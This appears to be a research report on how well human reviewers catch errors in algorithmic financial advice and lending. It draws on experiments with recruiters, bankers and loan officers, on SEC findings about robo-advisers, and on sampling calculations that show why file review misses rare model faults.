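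Suppose a reviewer thinks a file is worth checking only when the chance of an error is above 10%. If the model is wrong on 25% of files and she cannot tell which, she checks every file and corrects every error. If the firm then buys a better model that is wrong on 5%, she checks none, and five bad plans in every 100 reach clients, so the firm's advice gets worse even though its model has improved. This harm arises when a model is accurate enough to discourage checking but still makes errors.

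To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which job applicants to interview, based only on their mathematical ability. He built the CVs from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so he knew the right answers. Each recruiter judged 44 CVs and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The first 12 CVs were practice, with feedback. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI tool or one that was right about 75%, 85% or nearly 100% of the time, and told those with a tool how accurate it was.

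The figures below come from adding his estimated effects to the averages for recruiters who had no tool.

| AI tool | Recommendations followed | Correct interview decisions | Time per CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Nearly 100% accurate | 85% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

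In this experiment, recruiters with the 85% tool spent about as long on each CV as recruiters with no tool, while those with the 75% tool spent ten seconds longer. The weaker tool therefore seems to have made people more careful, although people often summarise the experiment as showing that good AI makes workers careless. The number of sections that recruiters opened on each CV, which Dell'Acqua used as another measure of effort, did not clearly differ between the groups using the two tools.

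The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The gap of one percentage point in interview decisions could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). Dell'Acqua also scored accuracy on a ten-point scale that accounted for recruiters' confidence. Users of the weaker tool did better on that scale, but the result was borderline (p = 0.05 and 0.06). Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy gap would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the effect on time and effort. He also points out that, besides giving different percentages, the instructions described the better tool as performing "very well" and the weaker one as performing "well". It therefore isn't clear which difference changed people's behaviour.

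### Catching more errors means raising more false alarms

A reviewer may approve a wrong recommendation because she is unable to tell that it is wrong, or she may approve it despite having doubts. Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities. The numbers in the following example are invented.

A model makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. The reviewer flags 60% of the wrong ones, so she catches six and misses four. She also flags 5% of the 990 sound ones, which makes 49.5 false alarms, or about 89% of her 55.5 flags.

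Her manager notices that nearly nine in ten of her flags are false alarms that waste time, and presses her to raise fewer. She cuts her false alarms from 5% of sound recommendations to 1%, but she is no better at telling sound recommendations from faulty ones. We can work out how many errors she will still catch by assuming that each recommendation makes her suspicious to some degree, and that she flags it if her suspicion passes a threshold.

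- For sound recommendations, her suspicion follows a bell curve with an average of zero, measured in standard deviations. Only 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.64 standard deviations above its average, so her original threshold was 1.64.
- For wrong recommendations, her suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width but with a higher average. She caught 60% of them, which means that this average was 0.25 above her threshold, at about 1.90. The distance of 1.90 between the two averages measures how well she can tell wrong recommendations from sound ones.
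- To flag only 1% of sound recommendations, she has to raise her threshold to 2.33. That is 0.43 above the average for wrong recommendations, and only about 33% of a bell curve lies that far above its average.

The reviewer now catches about 3.3 of the ten errors instead of six. Her false alarms fall from about 50 to about 10, but they still make up 75% of her flags because so few recommendations were wrong.

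Whether the manager was right depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If a false alarm takes $30 of an adviser's time, 40 fewer of them save about $1,200. The higher threshold also lets through 2.7 more errors, so it saves money overall only if each error does less than about $450 of harm. Betterment's clients lost about $160 per account on average, so a manager who considered one file at a time might well prefer fewer flags. But that calculation leaves out the main benefit of a flag on an automated service, which is that one suspicious file can reveal a fault in thousands of accounts.

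The reviewer's position becomes harder to defend as the model improves. If only one recommendation in 1,000 were wrong and she kept her original threshold, she would raise more than 80 false alarms for each error she caught, which few managers would tolerate for long.

The theory also helps explain why a model's written reasons can make review worse. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, discusses a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with language models in 2025, although people did better when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency. Explanations that have this effect lower a reviewer's threshold for accepting an answer without improving her ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The paragraph of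 reasons on the screen may have done this to the adviser who approved the house-buyer's growth portfolio.

### People also reject good advice

The recruiters using the tool that was 85% accurate were right only 74% of the time. As Collins observes, they would have done better to accept all its recommendations.

A rough calculation shows that the recruiters, as a group, overruled a good deal of sound advice and still accepted about half of the bad. Out of 100 recommendations, the tool was right on 85, and the recruiters rejected 26. Rejecting a wrong recommendation gained them a correct decision, and rejecting a right one lost them one. They ended up with about 11 fewer correct decisions than the tool, so they must have rejected 18 or 19 right recommendations and seven or eight wrong ones. The same calculation for the tool that was right 75% of the time implies that its users spotted almost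 every wrong recommendation, which seems too good to be true, so these estimates need some caution.

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. They found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even if they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. Dell'Acqua's theory makes the simplifying assumption that a check always finds the truth, so distrust, which prompts people to check, can only help. But real reviewers make mistakes, and an adviser who judges risk less accurately than the model will do clients more harm the more often she overrules it.

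Reviewers can therefore trust a model too little as well as too much. Nobody has established a general rule for which they will do, but the experiments give some indications. People follow a tool more when they hear that it is accurate, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did, though even people who read that their tool was right more than 99% of the time rejected about 15% of its recommendations. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, people are also more likely to accept a tool's output when they have other work to do at the same time. They are more likely to reject it after seeing the tool fail.

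The effect of experience is less clear. In Dell'Acqua's study, more experienced recruiters did better than less experienced recruiters with the weakest tool but worse with the two stronger tools, apparently because they relied more on their own judgement whichever tool they had. That helps when their judgement is good and the tool is poor, but experts can still become complacent, as Parasuraman and Manzey found.

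Little of this research involved financial advice. Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *Human interaction with automated aids*, reviewed it to help designers of robo-advisers anticipate how clients would use them. Experiments with bankers offer a closer test of how supervisors behave. Financial advice probably encourages both mistakes, because losses are easier to see than missed savings. A sound portfolio can fall by 20% in a bad year, and a reviewer who sees the loss may blame the model and start to overrule it. The same reviewer can't see a missed tax saving, and so has no reason to doubt the model.

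Distrust also does little to prevent errors of omission. A sceptical adviser can reject a recommendation, but when the model raises no alert, she has nothing to reject. She would have to check accounts that appear to be fine. In the cockpit experiment, students with an aid missed 41% of the problems it did not flag, even though the gauges were on the same screen.

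## What happens when finance professionals review a model's recommendations?

Finance professionals might do better than students or recruiters, because they know the work and have to answer for it. Nearly all studies of how bankers and loan officers use a model's recommendations are about lending. The professionals improved on the model in some of these studies and made no measurable difference in others. The most likely reason is that only some of them knew something about the case that the model did not.

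When a recommendation is a yes or no, overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right. If a model is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who overrides it at random will be right in only 10% of her overrides. To avoid lowering accuracy, she has to find cases in which the model is at least five times as likely as usual to be wrong.

### A fair model and a discriminatory one

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran the largest study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They asked whether human review stops a biased model from discriminating. In February 2023 they recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play applicants for jobs and loans. To represent performance at work, the applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could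 in five minutes. To represent repayment, each received a loan worth €4.30, which tripled in value, and chose how much to give back.

The researchers used these results to train two kinds of model. The "generic" models predicted how well an applicant would do from age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while the "fair" models left out gender and nationality. The generic models favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent.

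That summer, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The researchers showed 474 of them a fair model's grades and told them that relying on it would not lead them to discriminate. They showed another 477 a generic model's grades and told them that relying on it might. The other 460 had no AI. Everyone's pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. Most would have earned more by following either model every time.

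The professionals hardly followed either the fair model or the generic one, and they were no more likely to follow the fair one. Even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, which is close to chance. Professionals with an AI earned no more than those without one.

Yet the generic model still changed who was chosen. Professionals without an AI tended to favour women, those with the fair model favoured neither sex, and those with the generic model favoured men. The generic model also biased choices against Italians, and the fair model did not reduce nationality bias. A weak influence can have this effect if it always pushes the same way. If a model changes one choice in 20, the person choosing may barely notice, but over 1,000 choices, 50 applicants from the same group are rejected because of it.

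Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The Commission's own summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), goes further and suggests that human oversight may perpetuate discrimination. The experiment does show that oversight failed to prevent it, but the professionals followed the generic model so rarely that their choices were probably less biased than the model's would have been alone. They also lost most of the benefit of its predictions about performance, because they discounted its good advice along with its bad.

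The task gave them little chance to do so, and only a few euros were at stake. They had the same facts about each applicant as the model, but not what it had learned from the data, and working in banking doesn't teach people to predict who is quick at arithmetic. The researchers had also trained the models on the same 528 applicants whom the professionals later judged, so the advice was probably better than it would have been for new applicants.

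Thirteen of the professionals volunteered for interviews and workshops afterwards. They saw themselves as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They put the company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair when the two conflicted. They complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions or the AI's turned out well, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override.

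Thirteen volunteers cannot show how common these attitudes are. But if they are common, they matter a good deal for the cash allocations at Schwab and Ally Invest, because an employee who thinks her job is to represent the firm is unlikely to object to an allocation that earns the firm more money.

### Bankers with the final say

The study closest to financial advice took place at one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering whether to let customers invest in personal loans. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, trained an AI on about a million past loans from a lending platform. It used seven facts, such as the loan's size, the interest rate and the borrower's income, to predict whether a borrower would default. Its predictions were correct for 73% of the loans it had not been trained on.

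In September 2021, 27 experienced bankers each assessed ten loans using the same seven facts. They rated each loan's risk and recommended whether to invest. Then they saw the AI's risk rating and could change their minds. The researchers withheld the AI's own recommendation so that the bankers would have to think about the rating instead of copying an answer. They picked two of each banker's 20 recommendations at random, one made before seeing the AI's rating and one made after, and paid €10 for each that was correct.

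After seeing the rating, the bankers made the same recommendation as the AI 70% of the time. Their accuracy was three percentage points below the AI's, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.23). Yang and colleagues conclude that giving bankers the final say did not make the advice worse. But with only 27 bankers, the result is roughly compatible with anything from an eight-point loss in accuracy to a two-point gain.

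These figures also allow a rough estimate of how often the bankers were right when they disagreed with the AI. They departed from it on 30 out of 100 recommendations. For overall accuracy to fall by three percentage points, they must have been right on 13 or 14 of those and wrong on 16 or 17. About 45% of their disagreements were therefore right, just short of the half needed to keep accuracy from falling.

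That is better than chance if the AI was right on about 70% of these loans, since bankers who disagreed at random would then have been right only 30% of the time. So the bankers had some ability to spot the AI's errors, even with no extra facts and about a minute per loan. On the same assumption, they corrected nearly half of its errors but overturned nearly a quarter of its correct recommendations. A bank that measured only average accuracy might conclude that the bankers had no effect, when they had changed the advice on almost a third of the loans.

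### Customers trust advice more when a banker is involved

That autumn, the researchers offered ten of the loans to customers at two of the bank's branches. For each loan, a customer had €100 to invest or keep, and a lottery determined whose decisions would pay out for real. Customers decided once on their own and again after getting advice. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive advice from the AI, from a banker who had worked with the AI, or from a banker whose use of the AI they did not disclose. The last two groups received the same AI-assisted advice.

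The AI's advice and the bankers' advice were each right on seven of the ten loans. They differed on two, so the bankers must have corrected one of the AI's mistakes and added one of their own.

The final analysis covered 130 customers. They were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow advice from a banker with an AI than from the AI alone. The researchers adjusted for some differences in the advice each group received. On the four loans where the advice was identical, 79% of decisions matched the banker's advice and 68% matched the AI's. The effect was concentrated in the riskier loans. Customers followed a banker with an AI about as much as a banker who seemed to have worked alone.

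Following the advice paid off, because it was right more often than not. Yang and colleagues estimate that customers' payoffs were about 45% higher when a banker was involved. The gain in euros was probably much smaller, because the estimate uses a logarithmic scale, on which a total loss counts very heavily. If a default wiped out a customer's whole €100, preventing default for eight customers in every 100 would be enough to produce the 45% estimate.

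The researchers ran an online experiment in 2024 to find out why the banker made a difference, with 87 participants in the analysis. Everyone got the same advice and was told that it was right about 70% of the time. Participants who believed a banker had worked with the AI were still about seven points more likely to follow the advice. They did not seem to think that a banker made it more accurate. Asked beforehand, participants guessed that a banker alone would be right less than 70% of the time, and their guesses about a banker with an AI did not explain who followed the advice.

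Emotional trust, meaning comfort in relying on the adviser, did seem to matter. Among participants who were unsure of their own decisions, the banker's involvement increased this trust, and people who felt it followed the advice more. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that customers follow bankers more. It rests on 87 people and a two-question score, and emotional trust was the only one of five possible explanations that passed the statistical test.

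If a banker's involvement makes people comfortable without making them think the advice is better, it could also make bad advice more persuasive, as Yang and colleagues warn. Suppose a model gives 100 clients unsuitable recommendations. At the rates for identical advice, 68 clients would follow the recommendation if it came from an AI, and 79 would if it came from a banker. A banker who signed everything without checking would lead 11 more clients into a bad investment. She would have to stop 14 of the 100 recommendations to bring the number back to 68.

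The experiment did not test this directly, since its advice was fairly good, and clients may be quicker to reject advice that is plainly wrong. A banker also persuades more people to take good advice, so her signature could do more good than harm if the model is usually right. But a careless review could also do harm. The house-buyer from earlier might have wondered why 80% of her deposit was going into shares. An adviser's approval could settle her doubts, even if the adviser never checked when she planned to buy.

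### When loan officers improve on the algorithm

Results are more encouraging in some field experiments, which test people while they do their normal jobs. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang studied loan evaluators at a large microloan company in Asia. The evaluators made significantly better decisions, with less gender bias, when they had both a lot of information about the case and an explanation from the machine. Lu and Zhang attribute the improvement to deeper engagement with the case, which helped evaluators find connections in the data they would otherwise have missed.

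Tian Lu's other lending experiment, *The Power of Disagreement*, describes more specifically when an override helps. Lu explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the algorithm was already highly accurate, so evaluators usually did well to follow it. The researchers varied whether evaluators could see the main factors behind each recommendation. Seeing them did not make evaluators disagree much more often, but it made their disagreements more accurate.

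The useful overrides came mostly when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other. For example, an algorithm might reject a borrower because her income looks unstable while also listing ten years with the same employer. An evaluator who notices this has a specific reason to think the recommendation is wrong. The main benefit of these overrides was that evaluators turned away fewer borrowers who would have repaid, without a significant increase in bad loans. Evaluators who disagreed too often made decisions worse, as expected when the algorithm is accurate. Lu gives no figures for these effects in the interview.

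According to the article's introduction to the experiment, loan officers did better when someone encouraged them to evaluate the AI critically, but Lu describes a change in what they saw on the screen. A manager who only tells her staff to be more sceptical may get more overrides but not better ones. In the cockpit experiment, telling students to verify the aid's recommendations made no clear difference.

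These results also seem to conflict with the experiments in which explanations made people accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. This may be because the loan evaluators had a file to compare with the explanation, like the people in Kim and colleagues' study who had a source to check. An adviser who sees only a portfolio and the model's paragraph of reasons has much less to compare those reasons with.

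People may also help by finding out things the model has no data on. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Its AI analyses more than 20,000 variables about an applicant, then recommends whether to lend, how much, for how long and at what interest rate. The company randomly assigns each application to a loan officer, who usually meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who took the application, and then makes the final decision.

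The officers' notes show what they learned. One applicant had a pending lawsuit, which would look bad in a database, but the officer recorded that the applicant was the plaintiff. Another had a son who was willing to help pay the interest. Chen and colleagues call this soft information, meaning information that is hard to put into a standard form.

For loans approved in 2024, they compared the profit from the officer's terms with the estimated profit from the AI's terms. The difference varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 6% of the amount lent. We can use that figure to convert their main results into money.

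| Circumstances of the decision | Change in the officer's contribution per 100,000 yuan lent |
|---|---|
| The officer used soft information, such as family support or an explanation of a lawsuit | 210 to 450 yuan more |
| The officer shared a hometown with the borrower, was behind colleagues on approvals, or relied on an employee who was hard to monitor | 580 to 970 yuan less |
| There were signs of algorithm aversion or fatigue | 230 to 1,430 yuan less |

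Having officers review the AI's recommendations can therefore help or hurt, and by these estimates, the factors that worsen their decisions outweigh the soft information that improves them. Chen and colleagues treat loans to borrowers with other debts as a sign of algorithm aversion, because the AI should be better at complicated cases. But an earlier draft treated the same loans as a sign of complexity, and officers may simply find these cases difficult rather than distrust the AI.

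The officers' average effect on profit is also uncertain. Chen and colleagues now report that officers increased profit on average, but in an earlier draft they estimated an average loss of about 0.5% of the amount lent. In that draft, officers beat the AI on 52% of loans, but a small number of their decisions went very badly. Both estimates depend on assumptions because nobody can observe what a borrower would have done on the AI's terms.

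Another problem is that the data include only loans that officers approved. In the earlier draft, the AI had recommended rejecting 61% of them. The paper calculates profit on these loans as if the AI had made them anyway, on its own suggested terms. The comparison is therefore better evidence of whether officers set good terms than of whether they chose the right borrowers.

In mid-2024 the company began explicitly evaluating its loan officers on how many of their loans defaulted, as well as how many they approved. Soft information then became more valuable and problems such as personal ties did less damage, but fatigue and apparent algorithm aversion did more. Paying officers for quality seems to have made them use what they knew more carefully, without making them better at the parts of the job where they were weak.

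Chen and colleagues also describe a field experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta on trade credit, where a supplier lets a customer pay later. All the lenders saw recommendations from an automated system, and half had extra freedom to depart from them. Lenders with this freedom reduced credit risk more on average, especially for private companies without social media accounts. A system can presumably find the least data about these customers. By contrast, algorithms did better than human lenders in direct comparisons by Liu (2022) and Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), partly because people struggled to process large amounts of standard financial data.

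### What German banks leave to people

For *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 experts on consumer lending in Germany to see how banks divide this work in practice. Ten worked for lenders, and the others included debt counsellors, lawyers, and staff from the financial regulator and a credit agency. The study covers consumer loans of up to about €1 million.

The banks in the study use fixed rules set by management. The system shows a green light if the bank should generally approve the loan and a red light if it should refuse. If the result is unclear, it shows a yellow light, and the employee at the front desk passes the application to a risk analyst. The analyst can consider other facts and largely ignore the system's recommendation. Because only yellow-light applications are passed on this way, she has a specific question to answer about a limited number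 of cases, whereas an adviser with 40 plausible files has to work out which need attention.

A yellow light works only if the system can detect that a case is doubtful. It would not catch the error that turned the house-buyer's 60 months into 60 years, because a client with 60 years to invest is an easy case for the scoring rule. The system would give the wrong answer with high confidence and never send the file to the analyst.

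Staff can sometimes catch cases that an automated system misjudges. One bank adviser described a couple in which the husband had taken a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The payment easily covered the gap, but the system treated him as having no income. Another interviewee remembered applicants on parental leave whose loan the bank had processed by hand. Züger and colleagues propose "special case handling" as a distinct role for people in automated decisions. It depends on an employee who talks to the applicant, realises that the form has left something out, and has permission to bypass the system.

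The same freedom can hurt applicants. An adviser told the researchers about colleagues who refuse a sound business because another firm in the same sector once defaulted. A financial researcher said that at least one lender will reject a consumer loan if an employee has a bad feeling about it, even when everything else looks fine.

Some of the staff who worked with these systems also misunderstood them, calling them AI and overestimating what they could do, although managers explained that they were simple rules. An employee who thinks a system has learned from millions of cases may hesitate to question it, even if it only applies a threshold that her own managers chose. The interviews also suggested that employees are less willing to depart from a recommendation if they fear being punished for a mistake. Züger and colleagues did not measure whether any of this made the banks' decisions better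 or worse.

### Information, time and pay

The studies differ in what the reviewers had to work with.

| Study | Information the model lacked | Time or contact | Pay for good decisions | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaudeul and colleagues | None | Pairs of applicants on a screen | Yes | No gain in earnings from having an AI |
| Yang and colleagues | None | About a minute per loan | Yes | No clear change in accuracy |
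| Chen and colleagues | Learned from the applicant | About half an hour per application | Partly, and more from July 2024 | Better with soft information, worse with personal ties or fatigue |
| Züger and colleagues | Circumstances that the form could not record | Individual review of unclear cases | Depends on the bank | Not measured |

Pay alone does not seem to be enough to make reviewers improve on a model's recommendations. Gaudeul's professionals and Yang's bankers both earned more for better choices, but neither group clearly improved on the model. They could only reconsider facts that the model had already used, whereas the Chinese loan officers could get new information by asking the applicant a question. Lu's experiments suggest that people can also help by checking the model's reasons against the file, even if they cannot gather anything new. But the studies differ in many other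 ways, including country, task and model quality, so comparing them can only suggest what matters. A proper test would give some reviewers at one firm extra information, others extra time and others a bonus.

Lending also gives clearer feedback than advice. A borrower either repays or does not, so a lender eventually finds out which decisions were wrong. An adviser has more trouble learning whether her overrides are any good, because a suitable portfolio can lose money and an unsuitable one can do well for years. A lender also has a reason to want accurate reviews, since it usually loses money when a loan officer makes a bad decision. But a firm that gives advice may profit from a bad recommendation, as Schwab did from its cash allocations.

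The investment advice in the savings-bank experiment covered only whether to put money into particular loans. The bankers did not have to consider a customer's goals, other savings or tolerance for risk, which determine whether advice is suitable.

None of these studies measured supervisors at a robo-adviser, who mostly watch a running system and look at samples or totals. The studies all concern people who decide individual cases. The models in them made scattered mistakes about particular people, and a reviewer could in principle catch each one by examining that person's file closely. A reviewer could have examined any one of the trust accounts that Betterment's software had missed just as closely and still approved it, because a missed tax-loss harvest leaves no trace in the account.

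## Why does routine supervisory review miss model errors?

Routine review misses model errors when firms do not test the model's advice. The SEC's risk alert *Observations from Examinations of Advisers that Provide Electronic Investment Advice* (2021) reported that many robo-advisers did not test whether their platforms' advice suited clients. Nearly all the examined firms received a deficiency letter, which lists shortcomings for a firm to correct.

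Most of the firms had inadequate compliance programmes. According to a law firm's summary, Dechert's *SEC Division of Examinations Issues Risk Alert Regarding Electronic Investment Advice* (2021), some had no written procedures, and others had not adapted theirs to their business, put them into practice or tested them. The procedures often did not include checks that the algorithms worked as intended or that rebalancing happened as disclosed. Some firms offered another company's platform under their own brand (a "white-label" platform) and had no procedures for assessing that company's checks.

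Many firms also failed to ask periodically whether clients' circumstances had changed, according to *SEC Warns of Robo-Adviser, Discretionary Program Compliance Issues*, from NAPA, an association of retirement-plan advisers. Advice that suited a client at the start could therefore become unsuitable without anyone noticing. SEC examiners warned that firms without written procedures for supervising their platforms ran a higher risk of "unintended and inconsistent results" from coding errors, according to Stradley Ronon's *SEC Spotlight on Robo-Advisers* (2021).

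The number of deficiency letters is a poor measure of how many models had faults, because a firm could receive one for a misleading advertisement or a missing privacy notice. More than half the firms had problems with advertising. The examiners reported that "many" firms did not test their advice but gave no figure, and untested advice can still be sound. They also deliberately chose a varied group of firms, which may not represent the industry.

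Firms with better controls tested their algorithms at least quarterly, limited who could change the code, and told compliance staff in advance about substantial changes. They also produced exception reports, which list results that look wrong. Developers often reviewed these reports themselves, though many firms also involved other teams. Review by other teams matters because a developer who mistakenly believes that a form stores a value in years will probably read the report with the same belief.

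Firms with adequate compliance programmes received no criticism of their portfolio management, while firms with poor programmes often had several kinds of problem. This suggests that procedures help, although the same examiners judged both the programmes and the portfolio management, and a firm may have both good procedures and good engineers because it is well run.

Dechert objected that the SEC staff expected compliance, investment and software staff to coordinate to a degree that was "not yet practicable". Betterment had already adopted a modest version of this coordination. In April 2021, according to the SEC, the firm began to require compliance staff and experts such as software engineers to review its product disclosures together each year.

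After the examinations, some firms amended their disclosures and marketing, revised their procedures or changed "other practices", according to the alert as quoted in RegEd's *SEC Urges Stricter Robo-Adviser Compliance*. Most of these changes are to documents, and a firm can rewrite a procedure without anyone running the test it describes.

The SEC does not appear to have published comparable findings on robo-advisers since. In fiscal year 2027, its examiners plan to assess whether algorithms lead to advice consistent with investors' profiles, according to National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities*; the previous year's priorities included a similar item. A June 2026 risk alert addressed conflicts of interest, including how advisers manage clients' cash, according to Legal 500's *SEC Fiscal Year 2027 Exam Priorities For Investment Advisers* (2026), but it covered advisers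 in general. The examiners have more than 34,000 registrants to cover (SEC, 2026), so the firms themselves do most of the checking.

### Why reviewers see so little

Suppose a firm has 300,000 accounts and a reviewer needs 15 minutes to read each account's file properly. In a working year of roughly 1,500 reviewing hours, she can read 6,000 files, or 2% of the total. The firm would need 50 reviewers to read every file once a year, and a later change to the model could make their findings out of date.

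The SEC's findings concern procedures and tests, so they don't show how much of the problem came from workload. Some indirect evidence comes from lending, where Chen and colleagues found that Chinese loan officers made less profitable decisions when they showed signs of fatigue. The study did not measure missed model errors.

Speed targets make the problem worse. A manager can easily count the files a reviewer closes, but cannot count the errors the reviewer misses. A reviewer who has to finish 40 files in eight hours has 12 minutes for each. If she spent two more minutes on each file to look up why the client is saving, her day would be 80 minutes longer. In the same Chinese study, officers who had fallen behind their colleagues on approvals made worse decisions. Pressure to approve loans may have harmed their judgement, but weaker officers may also be the ones who fall behind.

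Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" for a review in which the reviewer cannot in practice exercise independent judgement, whether for lack of time, expertise, evidence, authority or a reason to object. Their paper is an argument and does not measure how common such reviews are, but it identifies a difficulty for managers. When a reviewer approves almost everything, a manager who looks only at approval rates will struggle to tell whether the model is very good or the reviewer is not reading the files. If the model is wrong on one file in 100, a perfect reviewer approves 99 of them and someone who signs everything approves 100.

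Reviewers may also spend their time checking paperwork and never assess the quality of the advice. In the case of the house-buyer whose 60 months became 60 years, a reviewer could confirm that she completed the questionnaire, accepted the risk warning and received the portfolio for band four, and find nothing wrong. To find the fault, the reviewer would have to ask whether she could still buy her house if shares fell by 30%.

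The best evidence that file checks can miss bad advice comes from reviews of human advisers. ASIC's *Financial advice* (2017) reviewed how five of Australia's largest financial institutions had overseen their advisers since 2009. The institutions had traditionally relied on complaints and file audits to find risky advisers, but their auditors missed some who broke the rules. According to the trade publication ifa, ASIC thought the auditors' competence was a factor but "unlikely to be the only reason".

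Complaints did not make up for what supervisory review missed. By the end of 2016 the institutions had paid about A$30 million to 1,347 customers, an average of roughly A$22,500 each. They paid only a fifth of the money in response to complaints, and the rest through programmes to find and compensate harmed customers. If customers with losses that large often failed to complain, a robo-adviser can't expect many complaints about a missing tax benefit of $76.

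Firms may also miss errors because they approve a model at launch and do little to check it afterwards. The SEC examiners' findings about missing tests support this, as does the timing of Betterment's errors. Betterment introduced tax-loss harvesting in 2014, and its two coding errors began in November 2015 and April 2016, so even a perfect test at launch would have missed both. Kasneci and Kasneci argue, as does the Mills Review, that firms should continue assurance throughout a system's life.

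Even a reviewer with enough time may see only the recommendation, not the rule or data behind it. Firms on white-label platforms generally cannot change the underlying code and depend on the platform's owner for information about it. Many told the examiners that the owner notified them of changes, but a notice helps only if someone at the firm can work out how the change will affect clients.

The house-buyer's reviewer needs to see the number that the program put into the rule. Seeing the rule alone would not be enough for her either, because it is sensible to let people with more time take more risk. If her screen showed "time horizon used: 60 years" beside a plan to buy a house in five years, she would probably notice the mistake in seconds.

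Reviewers may also lose the skill to judge a plan because they no longer make plans themselves. Bainbridge made this argument about plant operators, and it is plausible for advisers. A new adviser who has only ever approved a model's drafts may never acquire the skill. The banking experiments by Gaudeul's and Yang's teams do not settle the matter, because neither team followed people over months of working with a model. A firm could measure the loss by asking advisers to draft plans without the model, once before they start using it and again a year later.

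### How many files would a reviewer have to check?

Many compliance teams review a random sample of files, and the Australian regulator expects firms to do so for digital advice. Whether this works depends on how common the fault is. If a fault affects a proportion *p* of accounts, the chance that one randomly chosen file is free of it is 1 − *p*. The chance that all *n* files in a sample are free of it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, provided the sample is small compared with the total. The chance that the sample includes at least one affected account is therefore:

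1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Wash sales occurred in at least 31% of Wealthfront's tax-loss harvesting accounts. A random sample of ten tax-loss harvesting accounts would have about a 98% chance (1 − 0.69^10) of including at least one with a wash sale.

Suppose a rare fault affects 150 of 300,000 accounts, or 0.05%. The 150 comes from Betterment's database error, and the 300,000 is an assumption based on the SEC's finding that the firm's tax-loss harvesting had been turned on in more than 275,000 accounts by January 2023. A sample of 60 files would include an affected account only about 3% of the time. To raise the chance to 95%, the reviewer would need about 6,000 files, the full year's work calculated earlier.

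When a fault affects a small proportion of accounts, the sample needed for a 95% chance of including at least one affected account is about three divided by that proportion. For a fault that affects 0.05% of accounts, that is 3 ÷ 0.0005, or 6,000 accounts.

| Fault | Share of accounts | Chance with 10 files | Chance with 60 files | Files for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthfront's wash sales, whole trading history | 31% | 98% | Almost 100% | 9 |
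| The same wash sales, one quarter's trades only | About 2% | 18% | 70% | About 150 |
| Betterment's trust-account error, 600 of 300,000 | 0.2% | 2% | 11% | About 1,500 |
| Betterment's database error, 150 of 300,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 3% | About 6,000 |

The second row shows that a reviewer's chance of finding an error depends heavily on what is in the file. Wealthfront's false claim about wash sales lasted about 14 quarters. If each affected account had one wash sale and the sales were spread evenly over that period, only about 2% of accounts would show one in any given quarter. A reviewer who looked at ten files for the latest quarter would probably see no wash sales.

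Betterment probably had fewer than 300,000 accounts using the service while the errors lasted, which would make an affected account somewhat easier to find by sampling. If there were 100,000 accounts, the 150 affected ones would be 0.15% of the total. A reviewer would still need to check about 2,000 randomly chosen files, far more than most people would call a sample, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

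These figures assume that the reviewer recognises the fault when she sees it. If she notices it in only a proportion *d* of the affected files, *p* becomes *p* × *d*. Suppose she has a one-in-ten chance of spotting a wash sale because she is mainly checking that each portfolio matches its band. Her chance of finding Wealthfront's fault in ten full histories falls from 98% to about 27%. If she never compares the dates of sales and purchases, she has no chance of finding it, however many files she reads.

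Wealthfront's fault was so common that anyone who checked a few full trading histories for wash sales would almost certainly have found it. It lasted three and a half years because nobody reviewed those histories, or because the reviewers weren't checking for wash sales. A one-sentence instruction to check for them might have been enough to catch the fault, whereas a larger sample would have made little difference.

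Betterment's database error was different because file review was the wrong way to find it. Even a conscientious reviewer would have been unlikely to see an affected account. A reviewer who checked 60 files every quarter from April 2016 to January 2019 would have read about 660 files and had only a 28% chance of including an affected account. At that rate, she would have needed 25 years to reach a 95% chance. She would also have had to notice that tax-loss harvests were missing.

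A reviewer who checks a small sample of files can miss a model error that affects thousands of clients. If she finds nothing wrong in a sample of 60 files, she can be 95% confident only that any fault affects less than about 5% of accounts. At a firm with 300,000 accounts, nearly 15,000 could still be affected, even if she never misses a fault in a file she reads.

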